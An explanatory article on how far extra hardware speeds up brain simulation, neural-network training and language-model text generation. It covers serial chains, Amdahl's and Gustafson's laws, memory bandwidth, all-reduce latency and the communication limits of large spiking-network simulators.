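# How far more hardware can speed up brain simulation, AI training and text generation

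## Why some computations speed up with more machines and others do not

Parallel computing uses many processors at once on a single task, and the time this saves depends on the task. Some tasks can be split into independent pieces, so a thousand processors finish them nearly a thousand times faster than one would. In other tasks, each step needs the result of the one before, so most of the processors would sit idle. Simulating a brain, training a neural network and generating text with a trained network all lie between these extremes, and they respond to extra hardware in very different ways.

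A brain simulation represents neurons and their connections as equations, and a computer advances the whole network in small time steps. What a neuron does at one moment depends on its own state and on the signals that reached it from other neurons shortly before, so the computer cannot work out the second half of a simulated second before the first. Within one step, however, many processors can update millions of neurons at the same time. *A Modular Workflow for Performance Benchmarking of Neuronal Network Simulations* (Albers, Pronold and colleagues, 2021) notes that a simulation that controls a robot has to run in real time, and one that studies learning or brain development has to run faster than real time, because those processes take hours, days or longer in nature.

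Training a neural network means adjusting its parameters, the numbers, often many billions, that determine its output. The computer runs a set of examples through the network, measures the errors and changes every parameter slightly to reduce them. Each such change, called a gradient step, starts from the parameters produced by the previous step. The examples within a step do not depend on each other, so engineers can divide them among many chips. In the abstract, a run on ten thousand chips is the same computation as a run on one, according to *Sharded Matrices and How to Multiply Them*, in the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model* (2025) by Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind.

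A language model generates text one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time, a process called decoding. It produces each token from all the text so far, including the tokens it has already generated. Several chips can share the billions of multiplications that each token requires, but in ordinary decoding they cannot start on a token until the previous one is finished.

### Work and the serial chain

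Each of the three workloads is thus a sequence of steps, with operations inside each step that can be divided among machines. Computer scientists describe such a computation with two measures. The work, W, is the total number of operations. The depth, D, also called the span or critical path, is the length of the serial chain, the longest sequence of steps in which each needs the result of the one before. *Introduction to Parallel Algorithms* (Blelloch and Dhulipala, 2018) illustrates both measures with the sum of a list. Adding 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in any order. Adding them from left to right makes a chain of 1,023 steps, while adding them in pairs, then adding the pair sums in pairs, and so on, makes a chain of ten.

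The length of the chain therefore depends on the method as much as on the problem, and a better method can shorten it, but this sometimes takes more work in total. A binary search through a sorted list of a million entries compares the target with the middle entry, discards half the list and repeats, which takes about 20 comparisons one after another. Blelloch and Dhulipala also describe a search that divides the list into many blocks at once. With 1,000 blocks, it finishes in two rounds of about 1,000 simultaneous comparisons each, for a total of about 100 times as many comparisons as the binary search.

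If every operation takes one unit of time, then W, D and the number of processors P fix the running time T within narrow limits:

max(W/P, D) ≤ T ≤ W/P + D

The left side holds because P processors perform at most P operations per unit of time, so the job takes at least W/P, and no number of processors can shorten the chain, so it takes at least D. The right side goes back to Richard Brent's *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974). A machine with unlimited processors finishes the job in D steps. A machine with only P processors can carry out the same steps in order, using several rounds for any step that contains more than P operations. The last round of a step may leave some processors idle, which adds less than one unit of time per step and therefore less than D units in total. Lecture notes from San José State University credit Blumofe and Leiserson with a more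 practical version from 1994, in which a scheduler reaches the same bound if it never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready to run.

If a computation has a million operations and a chain of 1,000 steps, then with 100 processors W/P is 10,000 time units, and the bound means the running time is between 10,000 and 11,000. The exact time depends on how the operations are distributed across the steps. If every step has 1,000 operations, each takes ten full rounds and the total is 10,000. If nearly every step has 1,001, those steps need an eleventh round for the one leftover operation and the total is 10,990, the worst case under Brent's slightly sharper formula, D + (W − D)/P.

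With a million processors, the same computation still needs 1,000 time units. If the operations are spread evenly across the steps, a thousand processors are enough to reach that time, because no step has more than a thousand operations. The ratio W/D, here 1,000, is the average number of operations per step and also the greatest speedup any number of processors can give.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

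An older and better-known argument derives a similar limit from the share of a program that is hard to divide among processors. Gene Amdahl of IBM made it in 1967, against enthusiasts for multiprocessor machines, in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*. He wrote that data-management "housekeeping" made up about 40% of the instructions executed in production programs of the time and appeared to be sequential by nature. He thought a machine dedicated to one purpose might halve that share, but was highly unlikely to cut it to a third. Housekeeping alone would then limit the speedup from parallel processors to a factor of five to seven.

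Amdahl gave no formula. The one that carries his name appears in Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*. If s is the serial share of the running time on one processor and N the number of processors, then

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If 1% of the work is serial, 1,000 processors give a speedup of about 91 and 10,000 give about 99. The speedup can never exceed 100, because adding processors does not shorten the serial 1%. The formula is the same as Brent's worst case, with s equal to D/W.

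John Gustafson, then at Sandia National Laboratories, wrote his article because his group's results seemed to contradict Amdahl's formula. Three engineering programs with a serial share of 0.4 to 0.8% ran 1,016 to 1,021 times as fast on 1,024 processors as on one, while the formula gives between 110 and 200. Gustafson explained that the formula assumes a job of fixed size, which hardly anyone runs outside academic research. People who get a larger machine refine the grid or add detail until the run again takes as long as they are willing to wait. The parallel part of the work grows with the machine, while the serial parts, such as loading the program, stay roughly the same. Suppose the enlarged job takes one unit of time on N processors, and s′ is the serial share of that time on the *parallel* machine. One processor would need s′ + (1 − s′)N units to do the same job, and this number is the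 scaled speedup.

| Processors | Speedup on a fixed job, s = 1% (Amdahl) | Speedup on an enlarged job, s′ = 1% (Gustafson) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 990 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 9,900 |

Both formulas are correct, but they apply to different questions. The 1% in the middle column is a share of the time on one processor, while the 1% in the right-hand column is a share of the time on the full machine, and so a far smaller part of the total work. The Sandia result therefore did not disprove a basic law of computing, though *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988), a report in NASA's archive, recounts that newspapers and even *Science* suggested it had.

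Engineers now distinguish between strong and weak scaling. Strong scaling means adding machines to a job of fixed size to finish it sooner. Weak scaling means adding machines and enlarging the job in proportion, so that the time stays the same. Gustafson's programs show excellent weak scaling, which was what Sandia's engineers wanted, but this does not help a user who needs last year's simulation in a hundredth of the time. In his reply, Gustafson also lists the number of time steps among the things that users enlarge, along with the fineness of the grid. Extra processors can share the added work of a finer grid within each step, but they cannot make up for additional time steps, which must run one after another.

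Albers and colleagues note that enlarging a simulated brain network inevitably changes its dynamics, so run times at different sizes are not directly comparable. For a network of natural size, they consider strong scaling more relevant because it shows how short the run can get.

### Throughput and single-stream speed

If a company doubles its chips and uses the new ones to run a second copy of a language model, it can answer twice as many people, but no one gets an answer sooner. Its throughput, the total output per second over all users, doubles, while its single-stream speed, the number of tokens per second within one answer, stays the same.

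*Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025), a limit study from Nvidia's research arm, calculates how fast idealised chips could write a single answer and how much they could write in total, leaving out software overheads. With a context of about 4,000 tokens, 128 chips modelled on Nvidia's Blackwell generation could run Llama 3 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, at up to 776 tokens per second for a single answer. If the same chips serve as many users as their memory holds, total output rises to about 337,000 tokens per second, more than 400 times as much. Each user then receives 28 tokens per second, which implies that the chips are writing about 12,000 answers at once.

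Davies and colleagues use the term "weak scaling" in their own sense, for a pipeline in which different chips hold different layers of the model. Such a pipeline raises throughput but, as they point out, does not speed up an individual answer.

### Memory bandwidth

Brent's bound counts only the time for arithmetic. He states that he ignores the time for fetching data, storing results and communicating between processors. On AI chips, these steps often take longer than the arithmetic.

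A chip keeps a model's parameters in memory and has to bring them to its arithmetic units before it can use them. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that it can read this way. Which limit binds depends on how many operations the chip performs on each byte it reads. The roofline model, which ATPESC's *Tools Roofline* (2026) teaches to users of supercomputers, puts this in one line:

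attainable speed = min(peak arithmetic speed, operations per byte × memory bandwidth)

According to *All About Rooflines*, another chapter of *How to Scale Your Model*, Nvidia's H100 can perform about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second. It therefore needs to perform nearly 300 operations per byte it reads to keep its arithmetic units busy. If it multiplies a matrix of 3.35 billion bytes by a single list of numbers, reading the matrix takes a millisecond. Each two-byte entry is used in one multiplication and one addition, which is one operation per byte. The arithmetic therefore takes only about 3.4 microseconds, and the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

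If about 300 lists arrive together, the chip still reads the matrix only once, and arithmetic and reading take equally long. The chip therefore produces all the results in almost the same time as one. Much of the gap between throughput and single-stream speed comes from sharing the read in this way.

More chips also speed up the computation for a single list, up to a point. Ten chips can each hold a tenth of the matrix and read their tenths at the same time, so their bandwidths add up, but each chip then has only part of the answer.

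### Synchronisation latency and the all-reduce

The chips usually complete the answer with an all-reduce, an exchange in which every chip contributes a partial result and receives the combined total. With two chips, the first multiplies the top half of the matrix by the first half of the list, and the second multiplies the bottom half of the matrix by the second half of the list. Each gets a full-length row of partial sums. The chips then send each other their rows and add them, so both have the correct result and can begin the next step.

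With more chips, a common arrangement is a ring. Each of P chips cuts its row into P pieces. The pieces travel round the ring and collect contributions until each chip holds the total for one piece, and a second trip distributes the totals to everyone. *KernelSight-LM* (2026), a simulator of language-model serving, contains this formula for the time:

t = α₀ + 2(P − 1)/P × S/β

Here S is the size of the message in bytes, β is the bandwidth of the links between chips, and α₀ is the fixed time needed to start and synchronise the exchange. As the number of chips, P, grows, the factor in front of S/β rises from 1 for two chips towards 2. Adding chips therefore reduces each chip's share of the multiplication without shortening the exchange.

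When a language model generates text, the messages between chips are small, so the fixed time per exchange matters most. This minimum time before the next step can start is called the synchronisation latency. *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference* (2025) gives a message size of 128 kilobytes for a 70-billion-parameter model serving eight requests together. A link carrying 500 billion bytes per second would move that in about a quarter of a microsecond, but the actual exchange takes much longer. On four of Nvidia's GB200 chips, an all-reduce of small messages took an average of 11.0 microseconds with the ring method in Nvidia's standard library, and 2.37 microseconds with the new code introduced in *Every Microsecond Matters* (2026). The improvement came from software alone, so the 11.0 microseconds was not a physical limit. The new code shortened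 the wait between tokens by 8.7% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

In the limit study, Davies and colleagues assume that an exchange takes 0.2 microseconds among fewer than 16 chips and 1.5 microseconds among more, based on what other fast hardware has achieved. They conclude that latencies have to be around one microsecond for faster memory to be worthwhile. On four chips, the improved code measured above still takes about twelve times as long per exchange as they assume for a group of that size.

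Larger groups face another difficulty because an all-reduce is itself a sum, with its own serial chain of steps. If 128 chips pass pieces of a message around a ring, they need 254 rounds. In a method called recursive doubling, chips exchange with a partner, then pairs exchange with pairs, and so on. This takes only seven rounds, but each round carries the whole message. In the benchmarks of *Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*, Nvidia's library was faster than a rival library inside a single server, but across servers it took 1.5 to 2 times as long for messages of 512 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. The paper gives the rival's use of recursive doubling as the probable reason.

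Latency sets a minimum duration for each step, and these minimums add up because the steps in a chain run one after another. Suppose a step takes 1 millisecond on one chip, and chips that share the work must finish with an exchange that takes 2 microseconds. A thousand chips do the work in 1 microsecond, so the step takes 3 microseconds and the speedup is 333. Ten thousand chips raise the speedup to 476, and no number of chips can raise it past 500. If the step had a thousand times as much work, enough to take one chip a second, a thousand chips with the same exchange would reach a speedup of 998. The gain from more hardware therefore depends on how many steps the chain contains, how much work in each step can be divided among chips, and how short a step can become.

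## How a simulated brain advances through time

Neurons signal to each other with spikes, which are short voltage pulses. A spike travels along a cell's outgoing fibre to its synapses, the contact points with other cells. In a spiking-network simulation, each synapse has a strength, a delay and a target neuron. The simplest neuron model in wide use, the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, has a single variable, the voltage across the cell's membrane. Incoming spikes raise or lower this voltage, which otherwise drifts back to its resting value. When it reaches a threshold, the neuron emits a spike and the voltage resets.

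*State of Brain Emulation* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that this model needs 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per neuron per millisecond of biological time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which also tracks the ion channels that produce the spike, needs from a few hundred to well over a thousand. The most detailed network models divide each neuron into compartments, sometimes thousands of them, each with its own voltage.

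### Update, exchange, deliver

NEST is a widely used open-source simulator for networks of simple neurons. Pronold, Jordan and colleagues (2021), in *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*, describe how it spreads a network over many processes. A process is a running copy of the program with its own memory, and it holds a share of the neurons together with all the synapses that lead to them. The processes repeat three steps:

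1. Update: each process advances its neurons through a short interval of biological time and notes which of them spiked.
2. Exchange: the processes send each other the spikes from that interval.
3. Delivery: each process finds the synapses through which the incoming spikes pass and adds their effects to the target neurons.

The update can run on all processes at once, because it uses only input that has already arrived. Delivery can too, because each process has the synapses of its own neurons. Within a process, several threads (streams of instructions on separate processor cores) share the work. Two of them may try to change the same neuron at the same moment, and one of the changes could be lost. Some simulators prevent this with locks that make one thread wait for the other. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a simulator for models the size of a human brain, instead assigns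 each neuron to a single thread, and only that thread may write to it.

Machines have to wait for each other when they exchange spikes, because a process cannot begin the next interval until it has every spike that could affect its neurons during that interval. Processes that simulate more active brain regions have more spikes to send and can delay the rest.

### The minimal delay

Processes do not have to exchange spikes after every update, because a spike takes time to reach its target. This delay can be shorter than 0.1 milliseconds between close neighbours and longer than 10 milliseconds between distant neurons. The shortest delay in a model, called its minimal delay, is the longest interval of simulated time that the processes can compute between exchanges.

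Suppose the minimal delay is 1.5 milliseconds and all processes have exchanged their spikes up to time zero. A neuron that fires just after time zero cannot affect any other neuron until 1.5 milliseconds have passed, so each process can compute that whole interval without new information from the others. NEST typically updates neurons every 0.1 milliseconds, so it can make 15 updates between exchanges. A second of biological time then takes 667 exchanges instead of 10,000.

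Each biological second still takes 10,000 updates, performed one after another. The minimal delay only reduces how often the machines have to wait for each other.

Many synapses have delays longer than the minimum. A process receives their spikes at the next exchange but applies the effects later. Each neuron therefore has a ring buffer, a circular row of slots for the coming time steps. If a spike is due in 3 milliseconds, the process adds its strength to the slot 30 steps ahead.

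A few connections with very short delays can shorten the interval between spike exchanges for the whole network. In Feng and colleagues' model of the human brain, delays range from 1 to 354 time steps, with an average of about 76. Because the shortest delay is one step, the processes would have to exchange spikes at every step under the minimal-delay rule. CerebroSim instead gives each message its own deadline. It first sends the spikes that are due in the current step, then uses spare capacity to send later ones early while the processors continue computing. Usually, every process receives all spikes and discards those it doesn't need. Feng and colleagues report that their method raised the performance of the whole program by 59 to 262% over this approach, partly because the processes had fewer irrelevant spikes to sort through.

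### Why the messages are small

Neurons often fire only once or a few times per second, and a silent neuron adds nothing to the data that processes exchange. In the NEST tests, each process held 125,000 neurons. If they fire eight times per second on average, a process only has to send the roughly 1,500 spikes that occur in a 1.5-millisecond interval. Sending every neuron's voltage after every update would require almost 1.9 million numbers in the same interval.

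The average message in CerebroSim's human-brain model is 357 bytes, too small to use most of a network's capacity. Feng and colleagues note that links approach full speed only with packets of several kilobytes, and calculate that a 357-byte message uses about 4.4% of the bandwidth that an 8-kilobyte packet would. A process must also reach about 19,000 others on average. CerebroSim therefore bundles messages going the same way and sends them through intermediate processes, which unpack and forward them. Text generation also sends small messages between chips, so it faces the same difficulty.

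### Where the time goes

Few neurons fire at once, but each spike has thousands of targets. Every neuron in the NEST test network has 11,250 incoming synapses, so a process with 125,000 neurons holds 1.4 billion synapses. If each neuron fires eight times per second, the process makes about 17 million deliveries in each 1.5-millisecond interval, compared with fewer than two million neuron updates.

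Delivering a spike to a target neuron takes very little arithmetic. The processor spends most of the time fetching the synapse and the target neuron's buffer from memory. Caches, which are small, fast memories, work well when a program uses neighbouring data or the same data repeatedly. But the targets of a spike are scattered through memory in a practically random order, so the processor often has to wait for the slower main memory.

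In a second paper with the same main title, Pronold and colleagues timed the loop in a weak-scaling experiment, which adds processes while keeping the number of neurons and synapses on each one constant. The update took the same time at every size. Delivery took the largest share of the time, and in the original code it became almost four times slower between 2 and 512 processes. Beyond 512 processes, delivery's share fell below half because the exchange took longer.

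The slowdown in delivery comes from the way a larger network scatters each neuron's targets. Let S be the number of synapses on one thread and N the number of neurons in the network. If connections are random, a particular synapse comes from a particular neuron with probability 1/N. The probability that none of the S synapses comes from that neuron is (1 − 1/N)^S, which is close to e^(−S/N) in a large network. The expected number of different neurons with at least one target on the thread is therefore

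Nᵤ = N(1 − e^(−S/N))

In these tests, each process ran 12 threads, with about 117 million synapses per thread. With two processes, the network has 250,000 neurons, and nearly every neuron has about 470 synapses on each thread. NEST stores these synapses side by side, so a thread can read them in order. With 512 processes, the network has 64 million neurons, and a spike has only about two target synapses on each thread it reaches. The number of deliveries per thread is the same, but many more of them start with a jump to a new place in memory.

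Better software can speed up spike delivery without additional machines. In the original version of NEST, every thread read through all the incoming spikes and skipped those meant for other threads. Pronold and colleagues divided the spikes among the threads, which sorted them by destination before delivery. This halved the number of instructions for delivery and reduced total simulation time by up to 40%. In a second paper, they also made the processor request data before it was needed and overlap its memory accesses with other work. They report that their changes reduced simulation time by up to 50%.

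Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues (2025) consider communication between machines the main bottleneck for large networks of simple neurons (*Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs*). This is compatible with the NEST measurements, where the exchange mattered more as the number of processes grew.

Exchanging spikes can also take up most of the run time on a few processes if the network is small. Li (2026), in *A Unified Intermediate Representation and Execution Architecture*, simulated one second of activity in a network based on the wiring of a fruit fly's brain, with 139,255 neurons and 15 million connections. The median time was 4.23 seconds on one process and 4.06 seconds on four. About three of those four seconds went into exchanging and sorting spikes, so dividing the remaining work among more processes could have saved only about one second. The program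 made 30,000 exchanges, each taking about a tenth of a millisecond.

### The largest simulations

The usual measure of a simulation's speed is its real-time factor, the wall-clock time divided by the biological time simulated. A factor of 10 means the computer takes ten seconds to simulate one second of brain activity, while a factor below 1 means the simulation runs faster than the brain. Simulations of smaller networks have reached this speed, but those of the largest networks are far slower.

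| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Real-time factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse cortex on Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | up to 32 |
| Macaque visual cortex (Golosio and colleagues) | 4.1 million | 24 billion | 32 GPUs | about 15 |
| Random network (Li) | 860 million | 860 billion | 30 hosts | about 6,700 |
| Digital Brain (Lu and colleagues) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65 to 119 |
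| CerebroSim (Feng and colleagues) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | not stated |

A node, or host, is one of the computers in a cluster, and a GPU is a graphics processor, the type of chip that most AI systems also run on. The factors in the table can't be used to rank the programs, because the networks differ in firing rate, delays and level of detail. For example, the mouse model, which Kuriyama and colleagues presented at the SC25 supercomputing conference in 2025, has a similar number of synapses to the macaque model, but its neurons are biophysically detailed and each takes far more computation.

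In *Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (2022), Wenlian Lu and colleagues reported that their Digital Brain took 65 seconds to simulate one second of activity when neurons fired about 7 times per second, 78.8 seconds at 15 times and 118.8 seconds at 30 times. The running time less than doubled while the firing rate more than quadrupled, so much of the time at the lowest rate must have gone into work that does not grow with the number of spikes, such as neuron updates and fixed communication overhead.

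Lu and colleagues also had to deal with the brain's uneven wiring, since some regions have many more connections than others. They used a partitioning algorithm to assign neurons to GPUs, and divided the GPUs into groups. Wang and Aimone (2024) explain in *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* that GPUs within a group communicate directly, while a bridge forwards traffic between groups. This reduces the number of connections across the machine and the congestion they cause. Sending, computing and receiving also partly overlap.

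For CerebroSim, Feng and colleagues report computing times of 2,867 to 2,930 seconds in their weak-scaling tests, in which the largest network was the whole-brain model. They do not state how much biological time the tests simulated, so CerebroSim's speed cannot be compared with the Digital Brain's.

### How close to linear the scaling is

Weak-scaling efficiency is the time on the small machine divided by the time on the large one, so the ideal value is 1, or 100%.

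CerebroSim's efficiency fell only to 91% in the main simulation phase between 144 and 18,432 nodes. It fell to 77% when the time for setting up the network and finishing the run was included. This difference is smaller in long simulations, because the program builds the network only once.

Li measured a much steeper decline in efficiency in October 2026. The network grew from 86 million neurons on three hosts to 860 million on 30, averaging 1,000 connections per neuron. Simulating 100 milliseconds of activity took 237 seconds on three hosts and 667 seconds on 30, an efficiency of 0.355. Ten times the hardware did about 3.6 times as much work per second. Measured from launch to exit, including initialisation and collecting results, the efficiency was 0.529. Neither figure includes preparing the model on a central machine, which took 4 minutes for the smaller network and 78 minutes for the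 larger one.

Li attributes the losses partly to the exchange and ordering of spikes across the entire network. Some tables and message buffers on each process also grow with the total number of neurons, even though the process's share of neurons and connections stays about the same. The network was demanding because every population of neurons connected to every other. In CerebroSim's model, connections are much denser within a small region than between regions. Li's model also allowed delays as short as 0.1 milliseconds, a single time step, so a simulator that exchanged spikes once per minimum delay would still have had to exchange them at every step.

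Li ran each size only once, on hosts shared with other users, so the exact efficiencies are uncertain. CerebroSim's figures come from its developers, one of whom is the chief designer of LineShine, the Chinese supercomputer they ran it on. The two studies still show that near-linear scaling is possible, but it depends on the communication method and the network, and updating neurons in parallel does not guarantee it.

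CerebroSim's strong-scaling tests better show how much faster a given brain model can run. When Feng and colleagues quadrupled the number of nodes from 4,608 to 18,432, the whole-brain model ran about 3.8 times as fast, an efficiency of 94%. They could not test fewer than 4,608 nodes because the model would not have fitted into memory.

The half-brain model lost efficiency sooner. It ran at 93% efficiency when the number of nodes increased from 2,304 to 9,216, but at 71% on 18,432, so the last doubling made it only about 1.5 times as fast. Each node had less to compute, so the computation finished before the exchange of data between nodes did. The whole-brain model had twice as much work per node on the same machine, so most of its communication could still take place during the computation.

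### Memory and interconnect limits

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which machines can exchange data) have replaced processing power as the main hardware bottlenecks for simulations of mammalian brains.

CerebroSim's 18,432 nodes have a combined peak speed of about 2.2 million trillion operations per second, but the simulation sustained 24,440 trillion per second, about 1.1% of the peak. At 40 operations per neuron per millisecond, the upper end of the range for integrate-and-fire neurons, updating 86 billion neurons through a biological second takes about 3,400 trillion operations. At its peak speed, the machine could do that arithmetic in less than two milliseconds.

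Synapses take up most of the memory. Each synapse in NEST takes a few tens of bytes, according to Pronold and colleagues. Even at 20 bytes each, 100 trillion synapses need 2 petabytes, as much memory as about 31,000 of the 64-gigabyte GPUs that Golosio and colleagues used in their scaling tests. A larger brain therefore needs more machines just to fit in memory, before any extra machines can speed up the simulation.

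One way around this is to recalculate the synapses whenever a spike needs them. If a random-number generator produced the connections, the same starting number reproduces them. Feng and colleagues tested this on 144 nodes with a small part of the brain model. Together with a more compact index, it reduced memory use to 21.8% of the original. The method works only if synapses keep their initial properties, because strengths that change through learning have to be stored. Golosio and colleagues point out that the Digital Brain does not store information on individual synapses. Their own program does, and their largest completed test had 230 million neurons and 2.6 trillion synapses on 1,024 GPUs. They estimate that JUPITER, a European supercomputer, could hold about 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses this way.

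### Size and biological accuracy

A simulation with as many neurons as a human brain may not behave like one. Even the number of synapses it should have is uncertain. Feng and colleagues use 100 trillion, while *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), a later paper on the Digital Brain platform, puts the number in an adult brain at 1,000 trillion. The Digital Brain's 47.8 trillion synapses are nearly half of the first figure but less than a twentieth of the second.

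The wiring of these models is also partly guesswork. Feng and colleagues estimated the number of neurons in each region and the connections between regions from brain scans, which do not show individual synapses. They then drew the strengths and delays of the synapses from normal distributions. The strengths never change, so the model cannot learn. Feng's team left learning out because they considered the biological evidence too thin to set its parameters across a whole brain. Li's network has no anatomical basis, and he describes its size only as a fraction of the human neuron count.

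Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish between a simulation, which reproduces a system's outputs, and an emulation, which produces them through the same internal causes at a chosen level of detail. A model that meets their minimum requirements for an emulation could still be inaccurate, since accuracy depends on how well its predictions match measurements. Such measurements are scarce, and no method has yet recorded the individual spikes of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Recordings of normal activity alone are often not enough to determine a model's parameters, because many different sets of parameters can produce the same activity.

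Lu and colleagues fitted the Digital Brain to functional MRI scans of people at rest and during a visual task. These scans measure brain activity through blood oxygen. Wang and Aimone consider this an important step but note that the experiments depict the brain only "in broad strokes". The model's neurons are simplified and all of the same type.

Greater realism would make simulations require more computation and change which step takes the most time. Wang and Aimone think that learning and dendrites, the branching structures through which neurons receive signals, could eventually make neurons require more computation than synapses. The equations for dendrites are part of the update, which machines can carry out without waiting for each other. The mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku had about 62 neurons per node, compared with about six million per GPU in the Digital Brain, and Feng and colleagues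 cite it for strong scaling to more than 150,000 nodes. A more detailed brain model may therefore run slower on a given machine but speed up more when machines are added.

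## How much faster than real time a brain simulation can run

The largest brain simulations run far slower than real time, but smaller networks can exceed it, which helps researchers study slow processes such as learning. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers hope to run their models 100 times faster than real time. The paper's simulation of a small piece of cortex set a record in October 2026 by running 22.7 times faster than real time.

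Running a given network faster requires strong scaling, and the time that machines need to exchange spikes sets an upper limit on the speed.

### The ceiling on speed

Machines that share a network normally have to exchange spikes at least once per minimal delay. Let d be this delay and t the shortest wall-clock time in which the machines can complete an exchange. Each stretch d of biological time then takes at least t to simulate, however many machines there are and however fast they compute. Therefore

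speed relative to real time ≤ d / t

In many models d is 0.1 milliseconds. An exchange of 5 microseconds then limits the simulation to 20 times real time, and an exchange of 1 microsecond limits it to 100 times. To reach 1,000 times real time, the machines would have to complete each exchange in 100 nanoseconds. Light travels 30 metres in that time, so a computer more than 30 metres across could not do it even if its switches and software added no delay.

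Language models face a comparable minimum time per token when several chips work on one answer.

A longer minimal delay raises the ceiling, but not in full proportion, because the neurons still have to be updated at every time step. If an interval contains k updates and each takes at least a time u, the limit becomes

speed relative to real time ≤ d / (k × u + t)

If an exchange takes 5 microseconds and an update takes 0.5 microseconds, a simulation with a minimal delay of 0.1 milliseconds and one update per interval can run at most about 18 times as fast as real time. With a minimal delay of 1.5 milliseconds and 15 updates per interval, the limit is 120 times, and it would be 300 if updates took no time.

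### The cortical microcircuit

Developers usually compare the speed of their simulators on the cortical microcircuit, a model that Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann published in 2014. It represents the network under one square millimetre of the cortex's surface, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses. It is one of the smallest models in which neurons have both a realistic number of synapses and a realistic chance of connecting to each other.

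The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, which is also its shortest delay, so machines have to exchange spikes at every step. The connections are random, so no arrangement of the neurons would keep most spikes on one machine.

Each step involves little work. Schöfmann and colleagues assume an average firing rate of 3.2 spikes per second, so about 25 neurons fire per step. Each of these neurons has about 3,880 targets, which makes about 96,000 spike deliveries per step, and the computer also makes 77,000 neuron updates. Spread over their machine's 35,328 threads, that is about three deliveries and two updates per thread. More hardware can therefore save very little time on deliveries and updates, and the speed depends mostly on how quickly the machines can finish a step together.

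### From slower than real time to 22.7 times faster

Most of the results below come from a list that Schöfmann and colleagues compiled. The last column converts each speed into the wall-clock time per step.

| Year | Hardware | Speed relative to real time | Microseconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | SpiNNaker | 0.05 | 2,000 |
| 2019 | SpiNNaker, 12 boards | 1.0 | 100 |
| 2022 | NEST on two servers | 1.9 | 53 |
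| 2022 | IBM INC-3000, 305 computing nodes | 4.06 | 24.6 |
| 2023 | One RTX 4090 graphics card | 3.7 | 27 |
| 2023 | neuroAIx, 35 FPGA boards | 20.4 | 4.9 |
| 2026 | Four Graphcore chips | 22.7 | 4.4 |

SpiNNaker is a computer from the University of Manchester with thousands of small processors, built for neural simulation. Its designers planned for 1-millisecond steps, and it initially ran the microcircuit 20 times slower than real time with 0.1-millisecond steps. A year later, another team reached real time by redistributing the synaptic processing to suit this particular model.

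NEST ran 1.5 times faster than real time on one server and 1.9 times faster on two, so doubling the hardware increased its speed by only about a quarter.

The INC-3000 is a prototype with 432 FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can reconfigure for a particular task. In *Simulating the Cortical Microcircuit Significantly Faster Than Real Time*, Heittmann, Psychou and colleagues (2022) used 305 of them for the computation and one more to coordinate the rest. Each computing node sent the coordinator a message when it finished a step. Once all the messages had arrived, the coordinator signalled every node to begin the next step. Messages travelled through a three-dimensional grid of nodes and took about a microsecond per hop.

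Heittmann and colleagues measured this limit by having the nodes reply to the coordinator immediately, without computing anything. The round trip took up to 18 microseconds, so a simulation with 0.1-millisecond steps could run at most 5.6 times faster than real time on this machine. The actual simulation averaged 24.63 microseconds per step, nearly three quarters of which was synchronisation. In their design study, a circuit could update 32 neurons in about half a microsecond. The team also calculated the speed for more complicated neuron models and found that it varied by only about 7%.

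The graphics card in the table, a single consumer product, was nearly as fast as these 305 FPGAs. It did not have to send spikes to another machine.

*neuroAIx-Framework* (Kauth, Stadtmann and colleagues, 2023) shortened the exchange by wiring each of its 35 boards directly to every other board in the same row and column, so that a spike needed at most two hops. It also used no central coordinator. Each board waits only for messages from the boards it is wired to, and does so twice per step because a spike may need two hops. The boards can therefore drift slightly apart in time, so a brief delay on one does not immediately stop all the others.

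Their tests with smaller networks separate the time spent on communication from the time spent on computation. With only 77 neurons, the 35 boards ran 33.8 times faster than real time, taking about 3 microseconds per step. With a thousand times as many neurons, they still ran 20.4 times faster than real time, so most of the time per step did not depend on the size of the network. A single board, which has no other boards to wait for, ran the 77 neurons 124 times faster than real time, almost four times as fast as the 35 boards.

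In Kauth and colleagues' strong-scaling tests with parts of the microcircuit, adding boards raised the speed, but much less than proportionally. The full microcircuit needs many boards anyway, because each can hold at most 2,550 neurons.

The 2026 record came from chips that Graphcore designed for machine learning. Each chip has 1,472 cores, and each core has its own small memory, where it can access any location equally fast. This suits spike delivery, which accesses data scattered across memory. Schöfmann and colleagues also arranged the synapses so that each core receives spikes from only one group of neurons and does not have to search through all the others.

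The network needed at least four chips. It ran at 22.7 times real time on four but at most 15.6 times on eight, because the longer communication paths added more time than the extra cores saved. Dividing work unevenly among threads also slows the simulation, because every thread has to wait for the busiest one. In a statistical estimate for the fastest arrangement, the busiest of the 35,328 threads had about 18 spike deliveries in a step, compared with an average of 2.7.

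These records were set under slightly different conditions. The INC-3000 generated random background spikes for every neuron, while the two faster systems replaced them with a constant current, which leaves the network's overall statistics much the same. The Graphcore timing also excludes the time spent copying spikes to another computer for analysis. At the record speed, simulating a day of biological time takes about an hour, and simulating a month takes more than a day.

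### Why larger networks run slower

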